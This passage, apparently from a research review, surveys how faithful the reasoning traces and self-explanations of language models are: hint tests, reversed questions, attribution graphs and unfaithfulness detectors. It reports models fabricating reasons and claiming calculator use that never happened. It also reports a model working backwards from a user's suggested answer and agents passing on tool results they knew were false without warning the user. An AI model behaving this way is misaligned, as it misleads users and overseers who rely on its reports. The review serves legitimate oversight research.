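Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used an even stricter standard. They gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, such as a political leaning, and required the trace to state a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. All the models stated this decision more often when the prompt described the preference directly than when they had to infer it from material such as emails, and less often when the cue came through a tool. Scores again depended on the judge. GPT-5.6-Luna scored every model higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but the main findings held with both judges.

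A judge's agreement rate can also make it look more reliable than it is. The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of all the traces that mentioned it. These figures are consistent with about 16 in every 100 traces mentioning the hint. The judge would then find 5 of the 16, miss 11 and wrongly flag 9 others, while a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the labels 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

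An assessor can't sensibly compare rates from studies that used different hints and different judges. R1's scores of 39%, 59% and 74.8% could all be correct measurements of different things.

### What a high rate leaves open

Even a perfect score shows only that the model reports the planted hint. Barez and colleagues point out that the other steps in the trace may have had no effect on the answer, and that the trace may omit other important causes. For example, a model could acknowledge the professor every time but never mention that it also favours the longest option.

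A system can even reach a verbalisation rate of 100% without explaining its answers any better. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves this for a program that wraps around a model. A second model checks whether the explanation credits the hint. If it doesn't, the program removes the hint and the model answers again. A model that always gives the same output for the same input then returns to the answer it gave without the hint, so the case no longer counts as influenced. The only influenced cases left are those whose explanations credit the hint, which makes the rate 100%.

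The program may well be useful, because it stops a hint from changing an answer without the user's knowledge. But the proof assumes that the second model never makes a mistake. The program can remove only cues that someone or something has identified, and the score gives no information about causes that nobody looked for.

### Asking the same question in reverse

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unreported causes without planting any in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is bigger than X. One answer should be yes and the other no. If a model answers no to both and gives a sensible-looking argument each time, something other than those arguments probably influenced its answers.

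For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses, and the trace shown bases this answer on the places being in different hemispheres. When the question was reversed, the model incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. The trace shown for that answer bases it on the claim that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Neither trace mentions the order of the names, which was the only thing that had changed.

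The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as film release dates, with ten responses to each question from each of 15 models. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5%. And the model had to be less accurate on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. These conditions exclude pairs on which the model was just guessing.

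GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.04% (two pairs), with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens. Its rate rose slightly when the limit was 64,000. On some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information, it wrote a longer trace and made up reasons to answer yes or no.

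Changing the randomness of the sampling or using a stronger judge barely changed the results. Arcuschin and colleagues also collected 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions. About a quarter of the pairs originally flagged for those models may therefore have been flukes.

It is less certain that the models were making up reasons for an answer they already favoured. Changing the order of the names might lead a model to recall different facts, such as another release date for the same film. The trace could then accurately record the facts the model used, and the fault would lie in its recall. Arcuschin and colleagues think this explains only part of the pattern. Probes could partly detect the lean towards yes or no in the activations before the model wrote any reasoning, and some models kept the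 facts the same in one version while altering them in the other. The researchers accept that they haven't established whether the answer or the argument came first.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never failed the reversed-question test, yet it mentioned only a quarter of the planted hints that it used. These results are compatible because the rates have different denominators. The hint test counts only answers that a strong cue changed, while the reversed-question test counts all pairs, including the many on which the model had no bias toward either answer. A model with few biases of its own can therefore do very well on reversed questions and still not mention that a professor's opinion in the prompt changed its answer.

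## Comparing the report with the circuits inside the model

A hint test can show that a report left out a cause, but it shows little about how the model used that cause. To learn that, an assessor needs to compare the report with a description of the computation itself. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for producing such descriptions, called attribution graphs, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time.

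### How to build an attribution graph

A network's neurons are hard to use in an explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the first. It reproduces the output of the MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer of a transformer that process what attention has brought to each token. It does this with a much larger set of units called features, only about a hundred of which are active on any one token. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and many features represent something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

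Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a test that left out the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add terms that correct the replacement's errors, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

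With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is how strongly the source feature *s* is active and *w* is the strength of its connection to the target *t*. Adding up these products over all the sources gives the total input to the target, so the researchers can calculate how much each source contributed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes remain, and a researcher sorts them by hand into groups with similar roles.

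The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The Dallas experiment, which swapped Texas for California, was one such test.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues describe paths that run side by side when the model adds 36 and 59. One path handles approximate sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path handles only the last digits. The model has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, and the model answers 95. (Ameisen and colleagues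 also found a path of intermediate precision.)

Suppressing parts of the graph in the original model mostly had the expected effects. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model output 91. The account is therefore a good approximation.

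The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text with no explicit sum. Given a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature seems to be a general part of how the model adds, not a product of how the researchers phrased the arithmetic question.

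They then asked the model to give the sum in one word. After it answered 95, they asked how it got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. The explanation is partly right, since one path does combine the 6 with the 9. But it omits the estimate of the total and describes a carrying step that doesn't appear in the graph.

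The model gave this explanation after the fact, so it was not an unfaithful trace. The model could add but couldn't describe how, which shows a lack of self-knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to training, in which a model learns to add through whatever internal changes make its predictions more accurate, but learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text.

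The experiment doesn't test this idea, though it is plausible and resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain themselves from general theories. The researchers traced the source of the "95" but not the source of the words about carrying. The key-value cache still held states from the addition when the model wrote its explanation, and a graph of the explanation could help show whether the model used them. One published exchange also can't show how often the model would misdescribe its arithmetic.

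### Whether other models add this way

The finding that models add along parallel paths has held up fairly well. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used different methods on the open model Llama-3.1-8B and found 28 neurons in one layer that take part in addition. The neurons form separate clusters, each tracking the sum on a repeating cycle of a different length, such as 2, 5 or 10. A cycle of 10 gives the last digit, and longer cycles narrow down the sum's size. The model uses the same neurons to work out which month comes six months after August, first computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 into February.

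This is similar but not identical to what Claude 3.5 Haiku does. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also found largely independent circuits for the different digits of a sum, and *The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggests that Qwen3-4B computes digit sums and carries at the same time. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a more sequential process in Llama 3 8B, where carries, sums and digits become readable in a fixed order across the layers. These findings are compatible because a model can run several paths in parallel, each with several steps.

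Carrying is the hardest step to identify, and it matters here because a model that represents the carry internally could be partly right to say that it carried the 1. The benchmark study *MIB* (2025) swapped a suspected carry signal between problems in a Llama model, and the answers changed as predicted. But in those problems the carry always went together with the tens digit of the answer, so the study had probably swapped the tens digit instead. The test failed completely on problems in which the two were independent.

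Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had a similar problem with Olmo-3-7B. Probes could read the carry from the activations, but changing it there rarely produced the predicted answer. On 64 pairs of problems, one method did so in 12.5% of cases for the fully trained model, and another never did. Dalton acknowledges that the methods may be at fault.

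Dalton also studied the model when it wrote out its working. After reinforcement learning, blocking the model's access to a written statement about a carry disturbed its later predictions more than blocking a random statement. The model's claim to have carried the 1 may therefore be false when it gave only an answer, but true when it wrote the carry down and used it.

These studies are about how models add, not how they explain it. No one appears to have published a study repeating the self-explanation test on a newer model, so the finding about self-explanation is still based on one exchange with a model released in 2024.

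### Three traces and the computation behind them

Lindsey and colleagues also examined three cases in which the same model wrote its reasoning before it answered. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it found this by taking the square root of 64, as it had written.

The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out a calculation that their method missed.

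In the third case, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph shows the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then wrote down as the cosine. The true value, in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so a reader who checked only whether the step was roughly correct could have missed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer.

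Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working in the cosine problem consistently led to whatever the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

Changing the suggestion is a version of the hint test and doesn't require a graph, but a graph can locate the false step. Here the false step was the value of the cosine, and the multiplication that followed was ordinary arithmetic. The trace fails Barez and colleagues' completeness criterion because it doesn't show where the 0.8 came from.

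The graph doesn't explain why the model used the user's answer, because that depends on the model's attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find. Finding an unsuspected false step in an ordinary trace would be much harder.

### What the graphs can miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes and say even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An assessor checking one particular report would therefore probably not get a useful graph. A step may also be missing from a graph because the method failed to detect it. In the addition example, the interventions that changed a single digit are stronger evidence than the absence of a carrying step.

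Grouping the nodes by hand is another weakness, because two researchers could reasonably draw different diagrams from the same graph. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before running the interventions, which at least stopped them from fitting the groups to the results. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of this work. Once someone has trained a transcoder, producing a graph takes a minute or two for a model with 14 billion parameters, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, reports that several groups have rebuilt the method for small open models and reproduced many of the original findings.

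A more serious objection is that the transcoder may get the structure of the computation wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a transcoder on a toy network whose workings the researchers already knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with one-step connections that gave the same outputs. The training penalty that keeps the number of active features small can encourage this.

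This error complicates checking reports because it makes step-by-step computation look parallel, so a model that accurately described a sequence of steps could appear to be wrong. The addition result is less vulnerable to this error than most results, since Feucht and colleagues found parallel clusters in Llama's own neurons without using a transcoder.

### Training a program to compare them

Comparing an attribution graph with a reasoning trace takes an expert a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones by the structure of their attribution graphs. This tests whether the reasoning is sound, but not whether the model reports it faithfully.

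Shen, Tan and colleagues tried to detect unfaithful reasoning directly in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (May 2026). Their program, CIE-Scorer, picks a few tokens from each sentence of a reasoning trace, giving priority to tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change what follows. It builds an attribution graph for these tokens and compresses the graph into a vector, the internal description of the sentence. For the external description, it averages the model's activations at one middle layer over the words of the sentence.

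The program then links the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of description, and measures how badly they match:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[ \alpha \big(A_1(i,j) - A_2(k,l)\big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\, \lVert X_1(i) - X_2(k) \rVert^2 \right] \pi_{ik}\, \pi_{jl}$$

*X* stands for the sentence vectors, *A* for the strength of the links between sentences, and π for how the program pairs sentences from the two networks. The first term grows when the links differ, the second grows when the sentences differ, and α sets the balance between them. A large total marks the trace as unfaithful.

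Shen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B traces from FaithCoT-Bench, where human annotators had labelled each trace faithful or unfaithful. CIE-Scorer was more accurate than all 11 baselines on each of the benchmark's four sets of questions.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | 57.5% (planting mistakes in the trace) |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 68.0% (the classifier of Zhao and colleagues) |
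| Algebra | 77.0% | 73.7% (a language model as judge) |
| Biology | 78.0% | 70.2% (a language model as judge) |

The lead on algebra is 3.3 percentage points, although the paper's text gives it as 5.4. Detectors trained on other subjects also did poorly on algebra.

The ground truth is a bigger problem than the size of the lead. The annotators looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer already chosen. They couldn't see the computation, so their labels record how faithful a trace looked to a careful reader, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. CIE-Scorer learns from these labels which mismatches to count. A perfect score would show that it predicts the annotators' verdicts, which could still be wrong about the model. The external description also comes from the model's activations, so the program never directly compares the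 meaning of the words with the circuit.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) introduces VERITAS, a method that uses a different technique from attribution graphs. The technique comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and finds words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. The researchers compared faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question, layer by layer and at five stages of the trace, and collected the words most associated with the faithful ones, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new trace, VERITAS measures how strongly the activations match such words, where in the network they match and how this changes over the trace. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to label the trace faithful or unfaithful.

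The researchers used two benchmarks, FaithCoT-Bench and BonaFide. BonaFide contains 1,016 traces whose answers followed a misleading hint. A trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. These labels are more reliable because researchers supplied the hint that led to the answer, but they cover only one kind of omission, failing to acknowledge that hint.

The scores are for balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces. A detector that always gives the same verdict scores 0.5, however lopsided the data. Plain accuracy offers no such protection. In the full FaithCoT-Bench, 77% of the algebra traces are faithful, so calling every trace faithful would match the accuracy of CIE-Scorer in the table. (The share may differ for the Llama traces that Shen and colleagues used, and their other scores suggest that CIE-Scorer did better than this.)

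Across the five sets of questions, VERITAS averaged 0.749 when it read activations from Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama-3.1-8B. The best single baseline for each model averaged 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. The lead is smaller against the best baseline on each set, which averages 0.707 with Qwen3-4B.

Another limitation of VERITAS, which its scores don't show, is that other models wrote most of the traces. Wang and colleagues obtained the activations by running the finished text through Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. For those traces, the activations depend only on the question and the written text, so they contain no additional information about how the original model reached its answer. VERITAS may still be a good detector, but on those traces it is closer to evaluating the text than to comparing a report with the computation behind it.

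### Comparing the parts that decide with the parts that report

Researchers can get a better ground truth by training the cause into the model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose products for fictional characters, such as a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had hidden, randomly generated weights for five attributes, including noise and price. The models were shown only which product the character would choose. The researchers then asked the models to state the weights, and compared their answers with the weights implied by their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not use common sense to guess them.

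A version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters learned to make good choices before it could explain them. Partway through training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its stated weights correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report the weights.

The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each with one faithful and one unfaithful model that made choices about equally well. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then compared the two patterns of contributions on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, so the test separated the two groups on average without using the content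 of the reports.

In the faithful models, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the unfaithful models, reporting still did, but choosing relied most on layer 49. This fits the limit on what a transformer can read of its own past, since layer 38 can't use a result that first appears at layer 49. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report its preferences only if it stores them early enough for the layers that put them into words. In a smaller model, restricting training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate.

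The researchers built every faithful model on the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the earlier checkpoint, so the similarity score may partly reflect how much training a model had received. The choices follow a simple weighted sum, and the test would be harder to apply to a long argument in which each step uses different parts of the network.

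## Testing reports that cover several modules

Tracing a circuit inside one network takes specialist tools and often yields nothing useful. When a system has separate modules, the assessor can do much of the same work by recording what one module passes to the next and then changing it. A report about such a system contains claims about its parts, for example that the system read a number from a photograph or got a total from a calculator. The assessor can test many of these claims one at a time.

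### Logging the boundaries and swapping a result

In an invented example, the invoice assistant consists of an image encoder, a calculator and a language model, with no sub-agent. A clerk uploads a photograph of an invoice for 12 chairs with a total of 1,360 euros, says the agreed price is 85 euros a chair, and asks whether the total is right. The encoder turns the photograph into vectors. The language model processes them, sends "12 × 85" to the calculator, gets back 1,020, and answers that the supplier has charged 340 euros too much. When the clerk asks how it reached that answer, the language model writes that it read the quantity and total from the invoice, used the calculator to find the correct price, and subtracted.

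The assessor's log should contain the encoder's vectors, the exact text of the call and its result, the model's settings, the answer and the report. Some claims can be checked against the log alone. For example, if the report says the assistant used a calculator and the log shows no call, the report is false. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) proposes attaching rules to such a log and having software check them while the system runs. One rule for the invoice assistant might be that every figure in an answer must come from the photograph, the clerk's message or a calculation. The paper also proposes injecting faults into the services and memory that the system relies on.

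A log can't show that the model used the calculator's result, so the assessor replays the conversation up to the call and returns 1,080 instead of 1,020. If the model uses this figure, the overcharge becomes 280 euros, and the report should change too. Suppose 100 replays give these results:

| Answer | Report | Replays | Does the report fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 euros | Takes 1,080 from the calculator | 56 | Yes |
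| 280 euros | Claims to have multiplied without the calculator | 14 | No |
| 340 euros | Rejects the calculator's figure and multiplies again | 18 | Yes |
| 340 euros | Says the calculator gave 1,020 | 12 | No |

The answer followed the calculator in 70 replays, and the report acknowledged this in 56 of them, or 80%. A hint test would measure only this rate, because it excludes cases in which the answer didn't change. It would miss the 12 more false reports in the last row, which credit the calculator with a figure it never returned. A report on several modules can omit a cause that affected the answer or name one that didn't, so the assessor has to score the unchanged answers too.

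An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignores its calculator. The model can easily check 12 × 85 itself and may have rejected 1,080 because it was wrong. The assessor should repeat the test with harder calculations and errors of different sizes.

To test the encoder, the assessor replaces its vectors with those for an edited photograph that shows 13 chairs. The correct price is then 1,105 euros and the overcharge is 255 euros. While holding the rest of the system fixed, the assessor should normally let the calculator work as before rather than freeze its result at 1,020, because freezing it would make the test miss the main route by which the photograph affects the answer. If the answer stays at 340 with a working calculator, the model probably took the quantity from somewhere else, such as the clerk's message, and its claim to have read it from the photograph is doubtful.

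Real agents are harder to replay. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that a multi-agent system's state is spread over the agents' own contexts and files, the orchestrator's plan, and outside systems such as databases, and that nobody can replay a run exactly. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits the context at one decision point rather than rerunning the whole task, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step under the same model and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. An assessor also needs replays with the original value, to learn how often the answer changes when nothing has been edited.

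### When modules don't do what their names say

A neural module network turns a question into a small program and runs each step in a separate trainable module. For the statement "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, picks out the black ones, counts all the dogs and the black dogs, and compares the two numbers. The program looks like a ready-made report of the reasoning. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) checked whether the modules did these jobs.

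The researchers used statements about pairs of photographs. For 536 examples, experts marked the objects that each module should have picked out, and the researchers scored the match from 0 to 1. A network trained only on whether the final answer was right judged 71.2% of the statements correctly, almost as many as a comparable network without modules (71.7%). But its modules scored only 0.11, out of a possible 0.89 with the available object detector.

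The training had rewarded right answers regardless of how the modules divided the work. The counting module had access to the picture's features, so it could learn to do part of the finding and filtering itself. A module's input for one word could also carry information about other words. In one example, the module that should have found the llamas picked none. The researchers think its input for "llamas" also carried information about "eating", so it was looking for llamas that were eating.

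The researchers used a counter that couldn't see the picture's features, hid irrelevant words from each module, and first trained the finding and filtering modules on labelled objects. Together, these changes raised the score to 0.47, while accuracy fell to 68.7%. The first two limit the information that reaches a module. Such limits deprive a reporting module of information, but here they also stopped modules from taking over one another's work. In a second network, which answered questions about passages of text, training some modules directly brought their outputs closer to what people expected without lowering the network's performance.

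The score doesn't distinguish between a module that does its own job badly and one that does another module's job. In the improved network, the finding module averaged 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins. If it looked for safety pins and missed them, it did its own job badly, and a report that it looked and found none would be true. A swap test would separate the two faults. The assessor would give the counting module a corrected set of objects and check whether the count changed to match. Subramanian and colleagues compared the modules' outputs with expected outputs, so their results show that the program misdescribed the modules' work, but not how much each module's output affected the answer.

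### When a solver does the reasoning

A system can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving the reasoning to a program with known rules. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate a question into formal steps, which a solver carried out to produce the answer. For the triangle, the model would write code that squares 5 and 12, takes the square root of their sum and adds the three sides. A false total of 32 cm in the prompt can't affect the solver unless the model puts it in the code, where a reader can see it. With GPT-4 and Codex, a model for writing code, the method set records on seven sets of questions when the models were given only a few examples.

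The guarantee covers only the solver. *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, calls the reasoning faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition isn't quite right, because even if the model mistranslates the problem, the formal steps still produced the answer and accurately show how the solver reached it. But the solver has then solved a different problem, and a reader who checks only its steps would find nothing wrong with them.

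*From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) found that translation was accurate on synthetic logic problems built from clear templates, but less so on FOLIO and AR-LSAT, whose language is more varied. It judged the translations by the answers a solver produced from them, so a wrong translation that happened to give the right answer would have counted as correct. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) reworded problems without changing their logic and found that translations became inconsistent. A common fault is symbol drift, in which a model uses different symbols for the same thing. Suppose the rules say that anyone who owns a dog must register it, and that Lee has a dog. If a model translates "owns" and "has" as separate relations, the solver cannot conclude that Lee must register the dog.

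Rewording the problem is therefore a useful test of this boundary. If two versions mean the same but lead to programs that aren't equivalent, the wording influenced the answer and the formal steps don't show this. The assessor can also plant a hint, such as a professor's opinion elsewhere in the prompt that might lead the model to choose one reading of an ambiguous sentence over another. The program would record the chosen reading but not the opinion that prompted it. The solver's own steps are visible, so any undisclosed influence would be in the translation.

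After the solver runs, Logic-LM uses either fixed rules or a language model to turn the solver's output back into ordinary language. A language model could add reasons at this boundary that played no part in the solution, so the assessor should compare its final text with the solver's steps.

### What image-and-text traces owe to the image

People can't directly read the vectors that an image encoder passes on, so researchers have mostly tested the visual steps that a model includes in its trace. Some vision-language models alternate between text and visual steps, such as cropping part of a picture to look at it more closely. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that altering the visual steps barely changed these models' answers, while altering the text changed them significantly. They attribute this to training that rewarded the models for including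 visual steps in the right format, without checking the content of those steps.

The models may still have used the image. If the original image remained available, they could have taken the information they needed from it without the crop. A trace attributing the answer to the crop would then be wrong about the source, though right that the answer came from the image.

The strong effect of the text also needs checking. A model may follow an altered sentence because it tends to accept whatever a text asserts, not because its own reasoning depends on that sentence. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models, argues that earlier tests of this kind don't control for this deference, so it controls where the altered reasoning appears to come from. An assessor could present the same sentence once as the model's own working and once as someone else's remark. If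 the answer changes as much in both cases, the test has measured deference.

A log of tool calls is enough to catch a cruder fault, a false reference to an image crop that the model never made. *CodeV* (2025) describes a model called Thyme that often reasoned in text alone and implicitly assumed such a crop. Thyme also made decorative tool calls, which contribute nothing to the reasoning. Its rate of faithful tool use was below 10% on both sets of questions, but a model that seldom uses tools also scores low on this measure, so the figure exaggerates how often Thyme's descriptions are false.

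*Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses "visual faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean that each step describing the image agrees with the image. Models sometimes gave the right answer after describing things that weren't there, and sometimes gave the wrong answer after describing the image correctly. This measures the accuracy of perception. If the encoder misreads a 6 as an 8 and the model writes 8, the trace is wrong about the image but correct about what the model used. Testing whether a report is faithful requires comparing the trace with what the encoder supplied, by changing the vectors and seeing whether the trace changes. There appear to be no direct tests of this kind on after-the-fact explanations.

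### What agents do with a tool's result

Tools that return text are easier to tamper with. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran swap tests on 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They let each agent call web search, a sub-agent that summarised documents, or a program that executed code, then changed the part of the result that mattered. In a search for the German chancellor, for example, they replaced the name with Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. In the arithmetic tests, they scaled the result up or down and sometimes reversed its sign.

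The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the final answer contained the false content. The override rate counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool. These are the averages for plausible errors:

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Even when the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, the average adoption rate was 12.6%. Rates differed greatly between models, and could also differ between tools for the same model. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the wrong results from code but 67.7% of those from search, so an assessor can't test one tool and assume that the model treats the others the same way.

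An agent that gives a wrong answer because of a faulty tool can still report the cause faithfully by saying that it took the figure from the tool. The agents in this study often did worse. In some reasoning traces, they questioned a result and even stated the correct value, then gave the user the false one, and they rarely warned of the conflict. The user needs to see that doubt more than any other part of the reasoning, though a strict definition of faithfulness might allow the agent to leave it out because it didn't decide the answer.

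If an agent rejects a calculator's wrong sums because it can do them itself, it may not depend on the calculator's correct results either. The statement "I used the calculator" would then be accurate in that the agent called the calculator, but misleading about how it got its answer.

Gema and colleagues examined whether models disclose a tool's influence when the tool's result contains a cue about the user's preferences but isn't false. Their evaluation, FACE-Eval, has 5,100 samples, including 100 controls with no cue. It covers five kinds of preference, each with 20 scenarios and two opposing sides, such as liberal and conservative politics. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue comes from one of five sources, such as emails or browser history.

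The researchers put identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, so only the route differed. They then measured how often answers followed the cue and how often the traces of those answers stated a decision to tailor the response. From these they calculated the share of all answers that followed the cue with no such statement:

$$\text{unstated} = \text{followed} \times (1 - \text{stated})$$

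All 15 open-weight models stated decisions less often when the cue came from a tool, with drops ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. In every model, the share of answers that followed the cue without saying so was 3 to 21 points higher when the cue came from a tool. OLMo's 77-point drop had little effect on this share because the model seldom followed cues from tools.

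The study may overstate how much the cues influenced the answers. Each scenario appears with cues for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would follow half of them. The overall rates in the four conditions were close to that, ranging from 43% to 58%. The researchers included an answer only if the same model had stayed uncommitted without the cue. This makes coincidence less likely, but any extra text might prompt a model to take a side. If tool results influenced fewer answers, more of the matches in that condition would be coincidences, and their traces would have no decision to follow the cue to state. This could account for some of the gap, particularly for OLMo.

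Telling the models to attribute information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between the two routes for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about cues in the user's message, so a smaller gap can reflect worse reporting.

Gema and colleagues also gave whole transcripts to another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and asked it to detect tailoring. It had a 71% to 73% chance of ranking a tailored answer above an untailored one, where guessing would give 50%. Seeing the reasoning trace raised this by one or two points when the cue came from the user and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. The trace helped a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, in both cases.

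*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reuses FACE-Eval with a judge that must answer "not verbalised" when uncertain, so its verbalisation rates are deliberately conservative. In the original evaluation, the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and the model only continued from its result, a limitation that matters more for real agents. An agent that chose to search someone's emails might say either more or less about what it found.

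### Finding which agent caused a failure

When several agents work on a task, even an outside reader with the full log struggles to say what decided the outcome. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and asked language models to name the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong.

They defined a decisive error by intervention. Let τ be the record of a run, and let *Z* be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Correcting the mistake that agent *i* made at step *t* gives a new run, written τ with the superscript (*i*, *t*). The mistake is decisive if

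$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z\big(\tau^{(i,t)}\big) = 0$$

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause.

The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the one hand-designed system in the collection, the best result for the step was 8.77%. The task was hard for people too. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them at first.

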